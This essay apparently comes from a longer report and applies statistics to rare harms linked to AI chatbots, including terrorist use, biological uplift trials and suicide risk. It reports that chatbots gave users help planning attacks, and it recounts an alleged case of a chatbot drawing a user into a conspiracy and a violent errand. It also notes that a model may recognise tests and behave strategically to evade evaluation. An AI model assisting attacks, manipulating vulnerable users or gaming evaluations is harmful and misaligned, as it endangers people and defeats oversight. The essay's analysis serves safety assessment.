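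Counts from Europe and North America miss the armed groups that may use AI most. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in north-east Nigeria (HSToday, *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*). They told her that both main factions used AI to plan attacks and improve weapons. ADF Magazine reports that the factions had specialised units for this and trained their members. Juelich told the Washington Examiner that adoption was faster and more systematic than she had expected (*How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence*).

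Her interviews are good evidence that organised groups use AI routinely, but weaker evidence of how much it helps, because former members may exaggerate and nobody can observe the same battles without AI. The advice can also backfire. One faction used AI to learn how to jump trenches on motorcycles, and 18 fighters died in training while eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*.

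### Biological and chemical attacks

Few people outside governments have carried out a large biological or chemical attack. In 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon infected 751 people with salmonella, and nobody died. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo underground in 1995, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands. Its earlier attempts to use biological weapons killed nobody. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five Americans and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory.

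Failures are much more common than successes. There have been more than 40 plots and incidents involving the poison ricin since the late 1970s, and none caused mass casualties, mainly because the perpetrators' preparations were crude and very impure. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) takes this count from an Indian defence institute.

AI has already played a part in at least one such plot. In November 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor and two other men over an alleged plan to use ricin (PTI, *Gujarat ATS unravels Ricin poison terror plot*). Alexe writes that the doctor had used search engines and at least one chatbot for his research, but that investigators concluded he had not managed to produce the poison. Some of Juelich's interviewees said Boko Haram had considered mass-casualty weapons, although she describes the group's use of AI as conventional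 (The Decoder).

At least one plot involving biological or chemical weapons has been linked to AI. There is no public record of an AI-assisted biological attack that killed many people, so the number of such attacks appears to be zero.

### What the years without an attack exclude

For an event that has not happened, the rule of three works with calendar time just as it does with person-years. It has been about four years since ChatGPT came out. If AI-assisted mass-casualty biological attacks had occurred at a constant rate throughout that time, the 95% upper bound on the rate would be

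3 / 4 = 0.75 attacks a year

At that rate, the chance of at least one attack in the coming year would be 53% (calculation). For a model that has been out for three months, the bound is 3 / 0.25 = 12 attacks a year. Nobody believes the true rate is anywhere near 12, but that belief is based on the history and difficulty of such attacks, not on three months without one. Lowering the bound to one attack per century would take 300 years without an attack.

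Even these bounds are too optimistic. The model available in late 2022 was much weaker than today's, so the years without attacks that followed its release are weak evidence about the current risk. If only the past year is relevant, the bound is 3 attacks a year. Attacks also take time to prepare. If someone needs a year between a first conversation and an attack, only three of the four years count and the bound is 1 a year. Three months with a new model would then provide no information. The bound would double if investigators recognised AI's role in only half of such attacks.

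The years without an attack are also consistent with a large increase in risk. Suppose the rate was one attack in 50 years before chatbots, and AI raised it tenfold, to one in five years. The chance of no attack in four years would still be 45%, compared with 92% if AI had made no difference (calculations). Four years without an attack would therefore be only about twice as likely if AI had made no difference as if it had raised the rate tenfold.

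The calculation also treats attacks as independent, but a successful attack could inspire copycats, or a group that learned to use AI well could teach others. ICCT notes that jihadist groups already give their regional affiliates training and guidelines on generative AI. The rate could therefore be much higher after a first success than before it.

### Attempts and success per attempt

It helps to split the yearly rate into two factors:

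successful attacks a year = attempts a year × chance of success per attempt

If there are five attempts a year and each has a 1% chance of success, the expected number of successes is 0.05 a year. AI could raise either factor. If it doubled both, the expected number would be four times as high.

Failed attempts put a bound on the second factor, but a few failures don't bound it tightly. With no successes in five attempts, the chance of success per attempt could be as high as

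1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 0.45

or 45%. Forty failed ricin plots lower the bound to about 7% per plot (calculation). Since those plots took place over nearly 50 years, the corresponding bound on mass-casualty ricin attacks is about 0.06 a year. If AI tripled the number of plots and changed nothing else, the bound would rise to 0.18 a year. If it also doubled the chance of success, the bound would be 0.36 (calculations). The 7% is an average over mostly unskilled people, so it may be far too low for a trained chemist.

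Researchers know very little about the number of attempts. Digi24's *Arme biologice și otrăvuri după rețeta ChatGPT*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that hundreds of users asked ChatGPT about making or using biological weapons and poisons after an update in the summer of 2025. Some of these users may have been curious, writing fiction or testing the system, so the number of requests is not a count of attempts. Mediafax's *WSJ*, which relays the same investigation, reports that even people familiar with such exchanges could not tell whether they were tests or real efforts to make weapons. OpenAI banned the accounts but did not alert the authorities, so there was no police investigation that might have settled the question.

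Genuine requests are also hard to find among the 2.5 billion that ChatGPT receives each day. If 500 users each made 20 such requests in a year, that would be about one request in 91 million. A detector that wrongly flagged one request in a million would produce more than 900,000 false flags that year (calculations).

Chatbots could also raise the number of attempts by giving people a reason to attack. The family of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, alleges in a lawsuit that Google's chatbot Gemini convinced him of a vast conspiracy and sent him to Miami International Airport to destroy a truck. The New Republic reports that no truck appeared and that he later killed himself. Google claimed that the conversations were part of a lengthy role-play. If the allegation is true, Gavalas might never have attempted an attack without the chatbot. GNET suggests that people who form their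 views while talking with a chatbot feel they reached those views on their own, which could make these people harder to dissuade.

*US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reports that American federal investigators posing as ordinary users got four popular chatbots to help plan attacks. This shows that help is available, but such tests do not directly measure how many people want it or how much it would raise their chance of success.

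| Evidence | Attempts a year | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Known attacks and plots | A minimum, since some plots stay secret | A rough estimate, affected by police intervention |
| Dangerous requests to chatbots | A weak clue, since motives are unclear | Nothing |
| Tests of chatbots' replies | Nothing | Whether help is available, but not how much it matters |
| Trials with human participants | Almost nothing | The effect of AI on some of the necessary skills |
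| Years without an attack | Only the product of the two factors | Only the product of the two factors |

### A randomised trial with novices

The best way to measure how much AI helps is an *uplift trial*, a randomised trial of whether access to a model makes people better at a difficult task. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest public trial of this kind in a physical biology laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete tasks that model virus production. 77 participants could use leading language models as well as the internet, and 76 had only the internet. The models' safety classifiers were off. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, which had a representative on the advisory board but no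 authority over the design.

The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The relative risk, which here compares chances of success, is (4/77) / (5/76) = 0.79, and Hong and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

The main result therefore excludes gains of more than about 2.6-fold, but not a doubling. A simpler textbook method gives a calculated upper limit of 2.8. The interval is also compatible with language models cutting novices' chance of success by three-quarters. With only nine successes in the trial, different outcomes for one or two people could have changed the result considerably.

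Hong and colleagues expected success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them, so they planned for about 75 people per group to get 90% power. The internet group's success rate was only 6.6%. At that rate, they calculate that the trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds and 73% power to detect a tripling. Detecting a doubling of the success rate with 80% power would take about 320 people per group, and detecting a 1.42-fold increase would take about 1,500 (calculations).

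Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks in the trial. They estimated that access to language models makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The upper limit matches the earlier 2.62 by coincidence. Under the model, the probability of any gain is about 85%, and a doubling is also possible. They decided on this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

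Gains on individual steps may not multiply across a whole chain. In the same statistical model, a typical step is estimated to become 1.42 times as likely to succeed, but the three-task core sequence only 1.32 times as likely, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying the typical gain would have given 2.9 for three tasks and 5.8 for a five-step chain (calculation).

At 21 of the 22 monitored steps, a larger share of the group with language models succeeded. Partial progress is a surrogate outcome, and an unfinished procedure harms nobody, but it might matter outside the laboratory if people who would otherwise have given up keep trying. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model.

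Hong and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures. That fairly describes what they observed, but the interval is too wide to rule out a substantial increase. They acknowledge that the trial was underpowered and warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. Participants already had a laboratory and materials, so success was easier than it would be for someone starting from nothing. On the other hand, the models date from mid-2025, and more practised users might have got more out of them.

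Another trial from the same month found a much larger effect on a different outcome. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The two results are compatible, because someone can find the right answer on a computer and still fail in the laboratory. The laboratory outcome is more relevant to physical attacks, although the computer trial measured its outcome much more precisely. Language models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so Zhang and colleagues infer that the novices were not using them as effectively as they could. More skilled users or better interfaces could increase the gain.

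After biosecurity experts showed transcripts of dangerous chatbot replies to the New York Times, AI developers said that many of the tests had used older models and that the replies would not "meaningfully increase" an untrained person's ability to cause harm (Alexe). Current and former employees of leading laboratories, by contrast, say that chatbots give users credible plans for mass-casualty attacks (Mediafax).

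Both statements could be true, since a plan can be credible on paper and still be too difficult for the person who asked for it to carry out. The laboratory trial does not settle the developers' claim, because it does not rule out a doubling, which many people would call meaningful. The claim also covers only untrained people. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, so their result does not apply to a trained scientist like the one the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters.

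## Stating what the evidence supports

Two people can accept the same interval from the laboratory trial and still disagree about whether it excludes a "meaningful" increase, because neither has said how large an increase would be meaningful. Words such as "safe" and "comparable" cause the same problem.

### From a result to a claim

Suppose a company matches its chatbot accounts to American death records and finds that, in one year, 290 of 2 million adult users died by suicide, compared with 280 of 2 million non-users of similar age, sex and psychiatric history. The difference is not statistically significant. The company can turn this result into a claim in five steps. The figures in these steps are calculations.

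1. Name the event, the population and the period. Here they are suicide deaths, American adults who used the chatbot, and one year.
2. State the largest excess that the data do not exclude. Users died at a rate of 14.5 per 100,000 and non-users at 14.0. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.8 fewer deaths per 100,000 to 2.8 more, so the figure is 2.8.
3. Multiply it by the number of users. If 40 million similar adults use the chatbot, 2.8 per 100,000 is about 1,100 extra deaths a year. (The other end of the interval is about 700 deaths prevented.)
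4. Compare it with a tolerance fixed before anyone saw the data. With a tolerance of 3 per 100,000 the chatbot passes, and with a tolerance of 2 it does not.
5. List the assumptions that could change the answer.

The last step matters here because the chatbot passed so narrowly. If the matching missed a fifth of the deaths in both groups, the limit should be about 3.5. If the users were healthier to begin with and would have died at a rate of 12.6 without the chatbot, the limit should be 4.2. Either problem would change the result from a pass to a failure, and the confidence interval accounts for neither.

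Published risk tolerances for AI are hard to find. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer's framework a score of 0% for stating its risk tolerance in numbers, and finds no evidence that the developer consulted the public or regulators about that tolerance. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that the AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute, sets no specific tolerances. By contrast, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects reactor designs to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years.

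Reactors would have to run for 30,000 reactor-years without a meltdown to show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that meltdowns happen less than once per 10,000 reactor-years (the rule of three). Engineers instead calculate the frequency from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. Nobody has comparable figures for the steps between a chatbot's reply and a death.

A tolerance can also be too strict for any study to test. If the company with 40 million users tolerated only 10 extra deaths a year, it would have to exclude an excess of 0.025 per 100,000. Even if the chatbot were harmless, a study would need about 35 billion person-years in each group to have an 80% chance of excluding that excess (calculation), which is equivalent to observing more than four times the world's population for a year.

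### Three common sentences, rewritten

The studies in this table are invented, and the limits are calculations at 95% confidence.

| Common sentence | Data behind it | Claim the data support |
|---|---|---|
| "No evidence of harm" | 2,000 adults without recent suicidal thoughts used a companion app for three months. None died by suicide. | "The suicide rate among such adults was below 600 per 100,000 person-years. That is about 43 times the American rate, so the trial was too small to show whether the app raises the risk." |
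| "No significant difference" | In a one-year randomised trial, 60 of 20,000 people with a chatbot and 50 of 20,000 without one needed hospital treatment for self-harm. | "The chatbot added at most 153 patients per 100,000 people a year to a base rate of 250. We cannot exclude a 60% rise, and we did not measure deaths." |
| "No incidents in a million conversations" | 50,000 users held a million conversations in a month. The company heard of no suicides and thinks it would hear of one in ten. | "The suicide rate among these users was below 720 per 100,000 person-years, if we hear of one suicide in ten." |

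In the third case, the limit depends on the 4,167 person-years and on the company's guess that it hears of one death in ten, not on the million conversations.

When there is no room for the numbers, "this trial was too small to test for suicide" is an accurate summary.

### How much evidence is enough

A regulator deciding whether to allow the chatbot needs more than the limit of 2.8 deaths per 100,000. The decision also depends on how dangerous the chatbot seemed beforehand and how bad each kind of mistake would be. Kaur combines these two considerations in one formula.

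Let L be the cost of wrongly accepting a dangerous system, divided by the cost of wrongly delaying a safe one. If L is 100, one mistaken acceptance is as bad as 100 mistaken delays, so the regulator should accept the system only if the odds that it is dangerous are 1 to 100 or lower. These odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the result (dangerous relative to safe). The regulator should therefore accept the system if

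likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (L × prior odds of elevated risk)

With even prior odds and an L of 100, the ratio has to be 0.01 or less. Kaur calculates how many prompts a benchmark with no harmful replies would need to reach that ratio if the dangerous system fails twice as often as the acceptable one. The benchmark needs 915 prompts if the dangerous system fails on 1 prompt in 100, and 92,097 if that system fails on 1 in 10,000.

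The formula also works for the company's comparison of 290 deaths with 280. Suppose "dangerous" means that the chatbot raises the suicide rate by 20%. Each of the 570 deaths would then have a probability of 1.2 / 2.2, or 54.5%, of being a user's. If the chatbot has no effect, the probability is 50%. The likelihood ratio is

(0.545 / 0.5)^290 × (0.455 / 0.5)^280 ≈ 0.23

A regulator who started with even odds would now give the 20% rise a probability of 19%, which is far too high for an L of 100. If the company started with odds of 1 to 9 and set L at 10, its threshold would be 0.9, and the same data would more than meet it. To satisfy the regulator as well, the study would have to be about twice as large, even if the deaths split evenly between users and non-users (calculations).

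The answer also depends on how large an increase the regulator is worried about. For a 50% rise, the likelihood ratio is below 0.0001, which should convince both parties that the chatbot doesn't have so large an effect.

Evidence accumulates much more slowly for mass-casualty attacks. When comparing a rate of one attack in five years with one in 50, it takes about 26 years without an attack to reach a likelihood ratio of 0.01 (calculation). Many people would also set L far above 100 for such an event.

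Nobody can measure L, which covers more than money. If a chatbot might prevent suicides, wrongly delaying it could also lead to deaths, which would lower L. It is best to publish the likelihood ratio itself, so that readers can apply their own values for L and the prior odds.

### A reporting template

Kaur proposes a 22-field template for tests of a model's replies. A preliminary review of nine documents from AI developers found only one result with exact numbers for both harmful cases and trials.

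A report can give exact numbers but count the wrong unit. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early chatbot. On 4 of 328 prompts, the model gave a reply that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. But Anthropic had sampled five replies to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and the reply is the relevant unit because it is what users receive. If one bad reply was enough to count a prompt, between 0.24% and 1.2% of replies were bad (calculation).

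A template for acts by people can be shorter than Kaur's, but it has to cover how the researchers would have learned of an act. The last column uses the invented study as an example.

| Field | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The definition, and related harms that nobody counted | Suicide deaths; no data on attempts or violence |
| People | Who was in the study and who was not | American adults; nobody under 18 |
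| System | Versions, dates and typical use | Two versions, one year, 20 minutes a day |
| Comparison | The control group or base rate, and how it may differ | Matched non-users; current distress unknown |
| Observation | Person-years in each group | 2 million |
| Count | Events found in each group | 290 and 280 |
| Detection | How researchers find events, and the share they probably miss | Match to death records; perhaps a fifth missed |
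| Limit | Largest excess not excluded | 2.8 per 100,000 a year, 95% confidence |
| Scale | The limit multiplied by the number of users | About 1,100 deaths a year |
| Tolerance | The figure, who chose it and when | 3 per 100,000; the company, before the study |
| Strength | Likelihood ratio for a stated increase | 0.23 for a 20% rise |
| Vulnerable groups | Results for groups named in advance | None planned |

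Researchers can test the detection field directly. Kaur recommends trying a red-team method on a model known to be dangerous, and the equivalent here is to try the matching method on users known to have died. If families have told the company about 100 suicides and the match to death records finds 80 of them, the method misses about a fifth. The true share missed may be higher, since deaths that families report are probably easier to match than others.

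### The dispute over the burden of proof

The company's study is consistent with both 1,100 extra deaths a year and 700 prevented ones. Whether anyone should restrict the chatbot in the meantime depends on whether the company has to show that it is safe or those who want to restrict it have to show that it causes harm.

Developers tend to stress how many people benefit. *Sam Altman Lets Loose About AI Psychosis* (Landymore) describes an exchange in which Elon Musk told people to keep their loved ones away from ChatGPT. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that almost a billion people use it, some of them in fragile states, and that the company must protect them while letting everyone benefit. He has also used a base-rate argument. He estimated that if a tenth of the roughly 15,000 people who die by suicide each week use ChatGPT, about 1,500 of them may have talked to it before they died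 (Fortune, 2025).

In court, OpenAI denies causation case by case. It says that the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents are suing, "was not caused by ChatGPT", that he had long had suicidal thoughts, and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). It also blames his misuse of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Social media companies likewise contend that young plaintiffs cannot prove what caused their illnesses, writes Batt (2026), in *Social Media Giants on Trial in California as Courts Revisit Tech Immunity*. (Batt works for a legal group that sues technology companies.)

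None of them has stated a general rule, but the argument relies on the rule that an unproven rare harm is not enough reason to restrict a widely useful product. Requiring proof of no effect would keep every product off the market, since no study can provide it. Restriction can also cause deaths, because if the chatbot prevents 700 suicides a year, 700 more people would die if it were withdrawn for a year.

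Others want proof of safety first. The parents of Mathias Habib, a Lebanese 15-year-old who died by suicide in April 2026, are suing OpenAI and want children's access to ChatGPT restricted until an independent party has verified its safety (LBCI, *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib*, 2026). The advocacy group Common Sense Media ran its own tests of ChatGPT for Teens and calls it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, 2026). Among researchers, *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* recommends that developers show that risk is below a set threshold, as other dangerous industries do. Ryan McBain of RAND, who led a study of chatbots' answers to questions about suicide, asks for less, saying "We need some guardrails" (Fortune, 2025).

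Some argue that a test unable to detect a harm cannot satisfy a duty to show safety. Finding no suicides in a four-week trial has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it barely changes a regulator's estimate of the risk.

American courts usually require the person who sues to show that the product more likely than not caused the harm. This standard works badly for small relative risks. If a chatbot raises its users' suicide rate by 20% and prevents no deaths, it causes about one in six of their suicides. Every family relying on those statistics alone would lose, even though 40 million users would have about 1,100 extra deaths a year (calculation). Families therefore need evidence from their own case, such as transcripts. A regulator can act on the total without knowing which deaths the chatbot caused.

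Early rulings do not settle whether AI systems contribute to acts of harm. A judge let most of a family's claims proceed in a suicide case against the companion-chatbot company Character.AI (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025)), but that ruling only allows the case to continue. Two state juries have found that Meta's products harmed children. Meta is appealing, while New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, calls the outcome there a blueprint for other states (L.A. Times' *Judge nixes Meta's attempts to quash star witness* (2026)). Some defences do not depend on causation. In the suits over the Canadian shooting, OpenAI argues that it does not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities (Field's *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (2026)).

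Drug regulators have acted on both principles. The FDA put its strongest warning on antidepressants even though nobody had died by suicide in the trials. It removed a suicide-related warning from weight-loss drugs after two large analyses found no increase in risk.

The developers' best argument is that no feasible study could meet such a duty, given the figure of 35 billion person-years, so imposing it amounts to a ban. Critics can best answer that the benefits are just as unproven, because a study would have to observe as many deaths to show that a chatbot prevents suicides as to show that it causes them. The companies also hold much of the missing evidence. Laura Reiley, whose daughter discussed suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT before her death, has urged OpenAI to let researchers see dead users' conversations (Giacomazzo, in *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role*).

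Privacy is a serious objection to publishing conversations, but a much weaker objection to having an independent body match names with death records. The critics have the better case on this point. If missing evidence always counts in a company's favour, the company has a reason not to look. A large developer could meet a duty to run the largest study its data allow and to publish the upper limit it sets on the harm. Readers could then distinguish a limit of 2.8 per 100,000 from a limit of 600 per 100,000, which they cannot do when both are described as "unproven harm".

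### Combining evidence without counting a weakness twice

No single study is likely to satisfy a strict regulator, so most decisions will rest on several kinds of evidence. Analysts can multiply the likelihood ratios from these sources only if the sources' errors are independent.

Suppose that a benchmark, a trial and a monitoring programme all find no harm. Each would certainly find none if the chatbot were safe, and would have a 30% chance of finding none if it were dangerous. Multiplying the three ratios gives 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027. But suppose there is a 20% chance that a dangerous chatbot does harm by teaching users to hide their plans, which none of the three methods can detect. The probability that all three find nothing is then about 0.20 (calculation). A regulator with even prior odds and an L of 20 needs a ratio of 0.05 or lower, so it would accept the chatbot on the first figure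 and reject it on the second. Adding more methods that cannot detect this kind of harm would never bring the ratio below 0.20.

Kaur describes a similar bottleneck in tests of models. If a model recognises that it is being tested and follows one strategy throughout, all its results depend on that strategy, so together they can provide no more information than the strategy reveals. Kaur leaves open how to combine different kinds of evidence. A practical first step is to write down how each kind could miss the harm.

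| Evidence | What it contributes | How it could miss the harm | Overlaps with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism: tests of replies | What the chatbot writes to someone in danger | Replies that look fine may still do damage | Monitoring, if the same software scores both |
| Randomised trial | Whether use changes mood or behaviour | Too short; excludes people at risk | Other trials with the same exclusions |
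| Monitoring | Rare conversations among millions of users | Users who write nothing or leave | Any method that relies on what users write |
| Case evidence | The order of events before an act | Nobody connects the act with the chatbot | Lawsuits, press reports and databases that describe the same death |
| Linked death records | The number of deaths in each group | Users and non-users may differ | Other studies that match people on the same records |

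Overlap between sources can also exaggerate evidence of harm. The same death, Adam Raine's, appears in his parents' lawsuit, in newspaper articles about the lawsuit and in counts of deaths based on such lawsuits.

The most useful study to add is one whose main weakness the others do not share. The FDA's two analyses of weight-loss drugs were a good pair for this reason. One used trials that assigned patients at random, and the other covered diabetes patients in ordinary medical practice. Both could have missed a moderate increase in risk, but probably only through two separate errors.

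Researchers can also use different kinds of evidence to answer different parts of the question. Transcripts may suggest that a chatbot encourages secrecy in people who already have a suicide plan. A randomised trial can then test whether a redesigned version makes people more willing to tell a relative. In a study of linked records, researchers can define the vulnerable group as people with a previous suicide attempt before anyone sees the data on deaths. If the redesign makes people more willing to tell a relative but deaths in that group don't fall, secrecy was probably not the main cause, or the study was too small. The limit on excess deaths in that group would show which explanation is more plausible.
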